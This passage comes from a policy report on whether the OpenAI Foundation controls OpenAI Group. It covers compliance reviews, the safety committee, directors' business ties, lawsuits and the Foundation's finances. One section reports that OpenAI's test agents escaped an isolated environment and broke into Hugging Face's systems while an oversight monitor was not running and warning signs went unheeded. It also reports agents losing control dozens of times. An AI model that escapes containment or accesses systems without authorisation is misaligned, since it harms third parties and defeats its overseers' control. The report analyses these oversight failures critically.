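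OpenAI could comply with every term of the 2025 agreements even if the Foundation never changed a decision. For example, the Foundation could appoint whichever directors the managers prefer. Real control would show in decisions that cost the company money or delayed its work, and that its managers would not have made on their own.

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from a review that Not For Private Gain (2026) published in early September. The campaign, which had fought the original restructuring plan, checked 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially noncompliant, one partially compliant and one uncertain, and the deadlines for the other two had not passed. The eight commitments with presumed compliance cover matters such as private meetings with the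 attorneys general and training for directors, so the public would probably not have found out if OpenAI had broken one.

### The committee's record

The best evidence of control comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

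This sworn testimony suggests that the committee is more than a formality, since a delay can hurt OpenAI when rivals release new models every few weeks. But the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes do not include the names of the models, the committee's reasons, or the length and dates of the delays. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have happened before it. Kolter also had a reason to present the committee as effective, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

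The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for things they could easily accept. Blocking a model that managers badly wanted to release would be much stronger evidence of its authority, but Kolter's quoted testimony does not describe such a case.

The committee's effectiveness also depends on the standards it can apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but as of September 2026 the company had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore does not reflect the committee's place in the Foundation or its power to halt a release.

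The framework also left out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, its highest risk level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but it had not done so by September 1, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, and it had paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Not For Private Gain gave it some credit for these steps but objected that it was improvising safeguards it already needed. A committee without a fixed standard has to judge each plan largely on the terms that managers propose.

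In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European Union rules. It is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. For instance, it applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The campaign fears that OpenAI takes the older commitments less seriously because California can fine it for breaking the new framework but not the old one. This suspicion is reasonable, but it does not establish a breach, because OpenAI has kept the older framework in effect.

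Another watchdog, the Midas Project, complained in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed a watchdog's claim in February that it broke the same California law when it released an earlier model.

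### The second Foundation-only director

The OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9 that Paul Christiano had joined its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. He does not sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so his appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline.

The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI's first year under the agreements, said that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent. It called the timing "last minute" and suggested that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. The timing does suggest outside pressure, but the choice of director went beyond what the agreements required, since OpenAI could have appointed someone with no background in safety. Not For Private Gain had also said it would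 watch for a qualified new director as one sign of progress.

Two directors out of eleven still cannot do much without their colleagues. Suppose the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, and Kolter and Christiano want to remove a Group director who has neglected the mission. They would need six votes, so at least four of the nine directors who serve on both boards would have to join them. Those four would be voting to remove a fellow member of Group's board for decisions they had probably taken part in themselves.

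In Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studies mission guardians, worries instead that future directors could use the Foundation's powers as disruptively as the board did in 2023. He says the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". He and the campaigners agree that the Foundation has substantial legal power and that its current directors are unlikely to use it against management.

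### Directors' business ties

Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors serving before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six sit on both boards.

- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has invested in companies that supply or work with OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer.
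- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's services.

These ties create different temptations. The head of a bank that uses ChatGPT gains little if OpenAI becomes more profitable, although he might not want to lose access to its best models. An investor in one of OpenAI's suppliers gains directly when OpenAI expands. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreements, while Altman and D'Angelo both held shares in it. If the Foundation made OpenAI slow down, OpenAI might need fewer chips, and such investments could lose value.

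OpenAI can reply that most of Group's directors are independent, because Group's board decides who is independent and Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain accepted that OpenAI passes this narrow test, but said OpenAI might not be complying with the commitment because most directors have interests that could affect their decisions when profit and the mission conflict. It could not confirm who sat on the board's three committees of independent directors, or that the committees existed.

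### Staff for oversight

Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them supervise the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI itself, according to techyes (2026), an unofficial site that copied reporting on Kolter's testimony. The committee can ask those people for information, but they work for the managers whose decisions it reviews.

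Taylor's testimony at the trial added to the doubts. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the public benefit corporation does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair answer about research, which nobody expects the Foundation to conduct. But Taylor chairs the Foundation, and he did not mention its duty to supervise the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain took his answer as a sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit.

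Under the 2025 agreements, the Foundation can ask OpenAI Group for staff. Because the contract covering this support is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has refused such a request or the Foundation has never made one. A refusal would probably breach the agreements, while never asking would mean the Foundation's directors had chosen to depend on the company.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

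In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. It told the public on July 21.

The events before the attack matter most for judging oversight, because people at OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. Staff noticed unusual behavior by the agents in May but did not understand its significance. On June 27, employees linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the tests. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that a monitoring system it uses to detect misbehavior was not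 running on these tests.

It is unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the attack. Afterward, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, along with an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. Two days later, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what the committee knew, when it knew and how it responded.

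The committee may not have known about the warning signs, which would mean OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get bad news to the people who could have stopped the tests. More staff and a duty to report incidents would help with that problem. Alternatively, the committee may have known and let the tests continue because it misjudged the danger, which would call for different directors or clearer rules about when to stop.

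Kolter described a committee that reviews models before release and sometimes delays them, but in this incident OpenAI's agents caused the damage during testing, before the company released the models behind them. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have looked into the tests. A part-time committee that concentrates on final reviews might still learn of such problems too late.

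Not For Private Gain said the incident raised doubts about whether OpenAI was following the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions, and rated that commitment potentially noncompliant. The evidence for a breach is limited. The rule in Group's certificate binds directors, but employees made the known mistakes in June and July, and nobody has published evidence that a director weighed profit against safety in this case. The incident more strongly supports the claim that the Foundation was not supervising testing closely enough.

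OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and a faster response to dangerous behavior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When California sued the Foundation and Group in November over the incident, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major AI laboratory had found similar problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

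Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Anthropic has a different mission lock and Meta has none, so an incident alone does not show that OpenAI's structure failed. But Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because the company had found early signs of trouble and had not dealt with them properly.

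### Did the Foundation cause the pauses that followed?

After the incident, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It wrote in a policy essay published on November 30 that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A company that cared only about short-term profit would have been less likely to pause.

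We can learn less about the Foundation from the pause. The newspaper's account of the essay does not mention the committee, and managers had other reasons to act. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation that month, and another attack could have driven away customers and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. The pause would be clear evidence of nonprofit control only if the committee demanded it, but the committee may instead have approved a plan that managers brought to it or played no significant part.

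OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could make up for some of the committee's lack of staff if the assessors report their findings directly to it. If they report only to managers, the Foundation would still rely on the people it supervises to tell it about problems.

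### The missing mission report

OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward the mission could answer many of these questions. It was due by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain finished its review in early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Without the report, the public record of the committee's work is mainly Kolter's testimony and OpenAI's statement that the committee would oversee the investigation.

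The campaign wanted the report to define a "safety and security" decision, list the occasions when the committee had delayed or stopped a release, and state the committee's staff and budget. The campaign also asked whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival. The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could probably comply without addressing any of these points.

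Some critics believe that the mission has changed. Fortune (2026) reported that a tax form OpenAI released in November 2025 left out the word "safely", which had appeared in the mission statement on every earlier form. The new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had kept its promise not to change the mission. Fried doubts that the missing word will make much difference, because the agreements still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

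### A very rich charity with a small budget

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the Foundation's tax filing, which the New York Times obtained, valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of this was stock in OpenAI Group. The other $26.8 billion was the estimated value of rights to more shares, apparently the warrant from the recapitalization.

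The nonprofit spent very little before the restructuring. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the capped-profit company, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations.

In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved that much in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

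The Foundation's giving has grown quickly but remains small beside its wealth, since $1 billion is about 0.6% of $167 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the rule does not apply to the Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation. It also started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and nearly all of its new wealth is stock that does not yet trade publicly. A new organization could easily waste money if it tried to spend $8 billion in its first year.

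Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI's leaders do not act as if they had plenty of time. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money that helps society prepare is worth more now than in ten years. The Foundation has set no schedule for the $25 billion it pledged in October 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighs urgency against care.

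The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names five people. Jacob Trefethen, formerly of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, leads the Foundation's health work, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its work on protecting society from AI's risks. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, handles relations with other nonprofits. The other two run finance and operations. The Foundation was also looking for an executive director. It published a recruiting post in August but had not appointed a chief executive by September.

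None of these jobs involves supervising OpenAI Group, so the hires strengthen the Foundation as a donor but leave its oversight much as it was. The two roles can conflict. For example, the Foundation might hesitate to fund research that could reveal dangerous flaws in OpenAI's products, because its wealth depends on the company's share price.

Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation might pay for what OpenAI Group should fund itself. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner in a new national program to help workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. OpenAI also proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares, and did not rule out taking its own 5% from the Foundation's stake.

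### Would control survive a public offering?

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in November the company was aiming to list its shares in 2027. OpenAI has not said publicly what powers the Foundation would have after the listing.

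Selling ordinary shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because no one can change the powers of its Class N stock without the Foundation's consent. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to Group's certificate in the first ten months. It has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after an offering, Class N stock will keep its powers and the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right will remain in force.

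The greater risk is that the Foundation might agree to give up some control. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board that is preparing the offering, and the Foundation could more easily sell its stock at a good price if investors liked the terms. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements.

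Anthropic's offering suggests that OpenAI may not need to ask. Investors bought the shares eagerly even though they cannot elect a majority of Anthropic's board. But Anthropic was in a stronger financial position. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. A company that needs cash more urgently has less power to insist on terms investors dislike.

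An offering would also weaken a smaller protection, which is that the Foundation's shares make it harder for stockholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a Group director. When the Foundation held 26%, stockholders needed about 90% of the other votes. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if investors received new shares for all of that money. At that stake, stockholders would need about 86% of the other votes. If new shares sold in an offering made up a tenth of the enlarged company, they would need about 83%. Removal would still be difficult, but each sale of new shares makes it a little easier for stockholders to remove a director for putting the mission first.

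### Commitments and evidence

The assessments below come from campaigners who wanted stricter terms and had to rely on public information. Not For Private Gain made its assessments in early September 2026.

| Commitment | Evidence | Status | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove Group's directors | It still holds the Class N stock | Compliant | Not For Private Gain |
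| The safety committee can halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay, without public details | Compliant | Not For Private Gain |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The rule is in Group's certificate, but the Hugging Face incident raised doubts about practice | Potentially noncompliant | Not For Private Gain |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Minimum met, but not the intent | *OpenAI Report Card* |
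| Most of Group's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee, but six directors have business ties | Potentially noncompliant | Not For Private Gain |
| Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | The Foundation has hired for grants and operations, with no public sign of oversight staff | Potentially noncompliant | Not For Private Gain |
| The mission stays the same | OpenAI has announced no change since the restructuring | Compliant | Not For Private Gain |
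| Group publishes a mission report every year | None by early September; the first was due in late October | To be determined; later status unclear | Not For Private Gain |
| The attorneys general get notice before the Foundation gives up control | No known event has required notice | Presumed compliant | Not For Private Gain |

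## Who can go to court if the company abandons its mission?

Few people have standing, or the right to sue, to enforce a company's mission. State attorneys general have the broadest powers. Some donors and stockholders can also sue, as can the bodies that hold special shares, but most of them have little reason to do so to protect the mission. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain judged in a September 2026 review that OpenAI might be breaking three of its commitments. They cannot sue to enforce those commitments, and they ended the review by urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to take notice.

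### Why humanity cannot sue

American courts generally hear a claim only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury of their own. They leave dangers that everyone shares to elected officials. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and almost anyone could claim that a careless AI company puts them at risk, but a court would turn most of them away.

Charity law has a similar rule because, if every possible beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend much of its money defending itself against strangers who disliked its choices. Courts make some exceptions for people with a special interest, such as the residents of a home for the elderly that a charity wants to close. These exceptions suit small groups that the charity serves directly. OpenAI's charity is meant to serve everyone, so no group has a stronger claim than the rest, which makes the mission harder for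 any one person to enforce.

People injured by a company can sue over the injury. If OpenAI's directors released a model for the revenue even though they thought it was dangerous, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital could seek compensation for negligence. British Columbia is already suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Such a plaintiff must prove that the company caused the damage, and a court can award compensation without deciding whether the directors kept to the mission. If the dangerous model hurt nobody, the directors would still have violated the mission, but no member of the public could sue.

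### What attorneys general can do

An attorney general does not need to show a personal injury to sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta made his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California". He therefore represents Californians, but they have no say in whether he sues.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has strong powers over charities. A petition to Bonta published by the San Francisco Foundation cites California cases holding that all of a charity's assets are dedicated to its charitable purposes. He can issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit, which private plaintiffs cannot do. He can ask a court to remove directors or make them restore assets. He also has ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, much longer than a private donor usually has.

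An attorney general decides which cases to bring, and courts almost never order one to sue. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups skeptical of AI, has asked California Attorney General Bonta several times to investigate OpenAI. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that one request concerned OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. In another, described by the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a check on whether the Foundation was keeping to the 2025 agreement. The coalition can publicize a refusal but cannot appeal it. California also lets the attorney general authorize a private person to sue over a charity he supervises, but he can refuse to do so.

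In April 2026, OpenAI also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Elon Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to block its restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial weeks later.

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general to four-year terms, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026. Elections give attorneys general a reason to respond to a popular complaint, but few people choose one based on how they supervise charities. A newly elected attorney general may also drop a predecessor's investigation or pursue it harder. The two states have about 40 million residents, so most of OpenAI's intended beneficiaries cannot vote for either official.

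Money is another limit. State legislatures set the offices' budgets, and the same lawyers also handle cases ranging from fraud to pollution. Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides him, and OpenAI could easily hire many more. The Foundation's duty to pay for his outside experts does not cover an ordinary investigation.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident and other cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, the first of which relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the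 safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission.

The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. The term can apply to anything that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, not just to noise and smells. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

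In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these cases, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

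Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. California had secured quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers in 2025, but these evidently did not give him the information he wanted.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. His objection that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for an industry-wide problem has some support, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has ruled on either claim.

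Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both defendants liable, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The testing orders he seeks may matter more than any payment, because they would require OpenAI to run monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

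The complaint's caption cites only unfair competition and public nuisance law, and its introduction mentions neither charity law nor the 2025 agreement. Bonta had practical reasons for this approach. Unlike the agreement, unfair competition law binds both defendants and lets a court impose penalties. A nuisance claim lets him concentrate on what OpenAI did and the danger it created, whereas he would need evidence of what directors knew and why they acted to prove that they broke the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

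The unfair competition claim also gives some legal force to what a company says in public. A company may mislead customers if it promises strict control over its tests but does not exercise it. A promise to benefit humanity is probably too vague to support such a claim. Lévesque observes that Google DeepMind makes that promise too, although its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation.

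Under charity law, an attorney general usually acts on the charity's behalf to recover assets. Here, Bonta treats the Foundation as a wrongdoer alongside the company, so the Foundation might have to pay penalties from money meant for humanity's benefit. If OpenAI Group had to give up profits, the Foundation's stake in it would also lose value.

Bonta could bring the same two claims against a company with no mission lock, such as Meta. His lawsuit therefore enforces duties that all companies have, and it does not settle whether the Foundation kept its particular promises. But evidence from the case could help him bring a later claim under charity law or the 2025 agreement.

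Officials who have no authority over OpenAI's charity can also sue under general laws. Florida's Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on June 1, 2026, over the risks of ChatGPT. The ten-count lawsuit includes claims of negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT does to its users, the Associated Press reports.

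### Musk's lawsuit as a donor and rival

Donors have a better claim than the general public, but traditionally not a strong one. Once a gift is complete, the money belongs to the charity, and many courts let a donor sue only if the terms of the gift reserved that right or created a trust for a specific purpose. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million through an intermediary. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He argued that his gifts had created a trust for a specific purpose.

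OpenAI's defense was that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. It also argued that Musk lacked standing to enforce any trust as a donor because his money had passed through an intermediary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and let the case go to trial. Many wealthy people give through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds, so the opposite ruling would have prevented many donors from enforcing the terms of their gifts.

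Musk was also a competitor, since he had founded the AI company xAI in 2023. A rival has no right of its own to enforce a charity's purpose and can sue only over harm to its own business, as xAI did when it separately sued OpenAI, alleging theft of trade secrets about data centers. Musk kept his standing as a donor despite being a rival, but the rivalry gave OpenAI an effective argument. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

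The attorneys general did not take up Musk's cause. Bonta's office declined to join the lawsuit, and Musk answered in a court filing that it appeared to "misapprehend" his complaint, according to Law360's *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*. Musk sued without them, so a donor with standing can check officials who prefer to negotiate. But their reluctance also left a competitor with his own commercial interests to make the public's case in court.

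Musk asked for about $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims.

The ruling depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had wrongly profited at his expense. He filed the case in August 2024, so any harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. A third claim, that Microsoft had assisted the breach, had a cutoff of November 2021, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had not understood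 the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early planning should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed that any harm to him came before the cutoff dates.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, IBTimes Australia reported that xAI had appealed to the same court in the trade secrets case.

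Time limits protect defendants from disputes over events that people no longer remember well, but they are a serious obstacle to suing a company that moves away from its mission gradually. When OpenAI first took in investors in 2019, a donor would have had trouble proving that it had abandoned its mission, since the nonprofit still had control, but a donor who waited until the change was obvious risked losing the right to sue. The attorney general has ten years to sue, so he is better placed to challenge a gradual change, if he is willing.

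### Directors and the Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could take OpenAI Group to court. If Group refused to seat a director whom the Foundation had appointed, the Foundation could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide who holds the seat, as any stockholder or director can. It could also try to enforce the contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee an approval right. But the Foundation's board would have to agree to sue, and nearly all its members also sit on Group's board.

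The two who do not, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, might want to act without their colleagues. California law lets a single director of a charity sue over a breach of charitable trust, but this might not help them because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's supreme court has refused to let directors of a business corporation sue on its behalf merely because they are directors, though a court might treat a charity differently because it has no stockholders. Their surest option is to take evidence to an attorney general.

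### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

To sue over the balancing duty in Delaware, stockholders must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

This rule makes a great difference to Anthropic and OpenAI.

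| Company | Valuation | Value of 2% | Smallest holding that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group, unlisted, March 2026 | $852 billion | About $17 billion | About $17 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, at its offering price | About $1.5 trillion | About $30 billion | $2 million |

At OpenAI, only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few of the largest investors could meet the threshold alone. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares, or roughly 0.00013% of the company, would meet the $2 million threshold. Two thousand people with $1,000 of shares each could qualify together. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027 as planned, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

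Stockholders who qualify to sue on a company's behalf must also have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, and they normally have to ask the board to act first or show why asking would be pointless. They then have to overcome the safe harbor, and the company may have shielded its directors from paying damages. They could ask a court to stop a decision or make the board reconsider it, but any money they won would normally go to the company.

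A stockholder can also use the balancing duty against the mission. An investor with $2 million of Anthropic shares could sue, claiming that the board gave up too much profit by delaying a model. The safe harbor would probably defeat that claim too, but investors have a stronger motive to sue over lost profit than to defend the mission. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* also sued over money.

Letting more investors sue is therefore different from letting the public sue. An advocacy group could raise $2 million and buy shares, but it would be suing as an owner over a duty that directors do not owe to the public. Most stockholders who sued to make a company put its mission first would be asking a court to lower the value of their own shares. People with no money to invest would still depend on others to sue.

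OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they have nothing to balance. The 2% threshold applies to suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and a court might decide that it does not apply to a suit over this stricter rule. A small stockholder, such as an employee who owns OpenAI shares, might then be able to sue. No court has considered this question.

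### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement?

No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general cannot supervise it the way California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation. A state could still sue Anthropic under general laws like those in Bonta's case. An official might argue that a trust for humanity's long-term benefit is charitable, but the trust's single share pays no dividend, so the trustees have little property for charity law to protect.

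Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue careless trustees, its designers have to give someone else that right. According to Morley and colleagues, the original agreement gave it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough share of the company for long enough. The lawyers do not give the exact percentage or holding period.

This arrangement works best against trustees who abuse their position, for example by appointing friends to the board or using confidential information for their own gain. If trustees were instead too deferential and kept reappointing directors who neglected safety for growth, Anthropic's managers would have no reason to sue, and stockholders might welcome the extra profit. Under general trust law, a trustee can usually sue fellow trustees to stop a breach, so a trustee who disagreed with the others might be the best hope of stopping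 them. But the others could remove that trustee within a year by declining to reelect them.

Trustees who want to use their power have better access to the courts. As the holder of the Class T share, the Trust could ask the Court of Chancery to confirm a director's election if the company or its founders disputed it. The court could protect the Trust's right to choose directors but could not tell the trustees whom to choose. If stockholders had used the override rules to change the Trust, the trustees would have to show that the change broke those rules.

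| Claimant | Legal basis | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Ordinary law on injuries, such as negligence | Compensation | No right to enforce the mission itself |
| Attorney general supervising OpenAI's charity | Charity law and the 2025 agreements | Recovery of assets, removal of charity directors, orders to keep promises | The official's discretion and limited reach over OpenAI Group |
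| Attorney general enforcing general law | Unfair competition, consumer protection, public nuisance | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits | Must prove a violation that does not depend on the mission |
| Donor | A charitable trust created by the gift | Return of assets to the charity, reversal of transactions | Proving the trust and suing in time |
| Rival company | Harm to its own business | Damages or court orders | No right to enforce a charity's purpose |
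| Ordinary stockholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors' duty to balance interests | Mainly court orders | Ownership threshold, safe harbor and little financial reason to sue for the mission |
| OpenAI Foundation | Class N stock and contracts with OpenAI Group | Orders to seat directors or respect the safety committee's approval right | Nearly all its directors also govern OpenAI Group |
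| Anthropic's trustees | Class T stock | Orders confirming the directors they elect | Stockholders' power to change the Trust |
| Anthropic and its large, long-term stockholders | The trust agreement | Orders against the trustees | Little reason to sue trustees who defer to management |

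## Have mission-locked companies in other industries kept to their missions?

Some foundation-controlled companies have lasted for generations, but most of their foundations need them to make money, so their success is little evidence of whether a mission lock can make a company give money up. The closest precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board oversaw the social mission for two decades and then lost a public fight with the owner. The nonprofit American health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s are another useful comparison, because state officials had to decide what the public should get in return.

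### Companies that belong to foundations

In northern Europe, founders have often left a business to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that has no owners and whose board picks its own successors. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in Denmark, about 400 of which are economically important because they own companies. Danish foundations control the shipping group Maersk, the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

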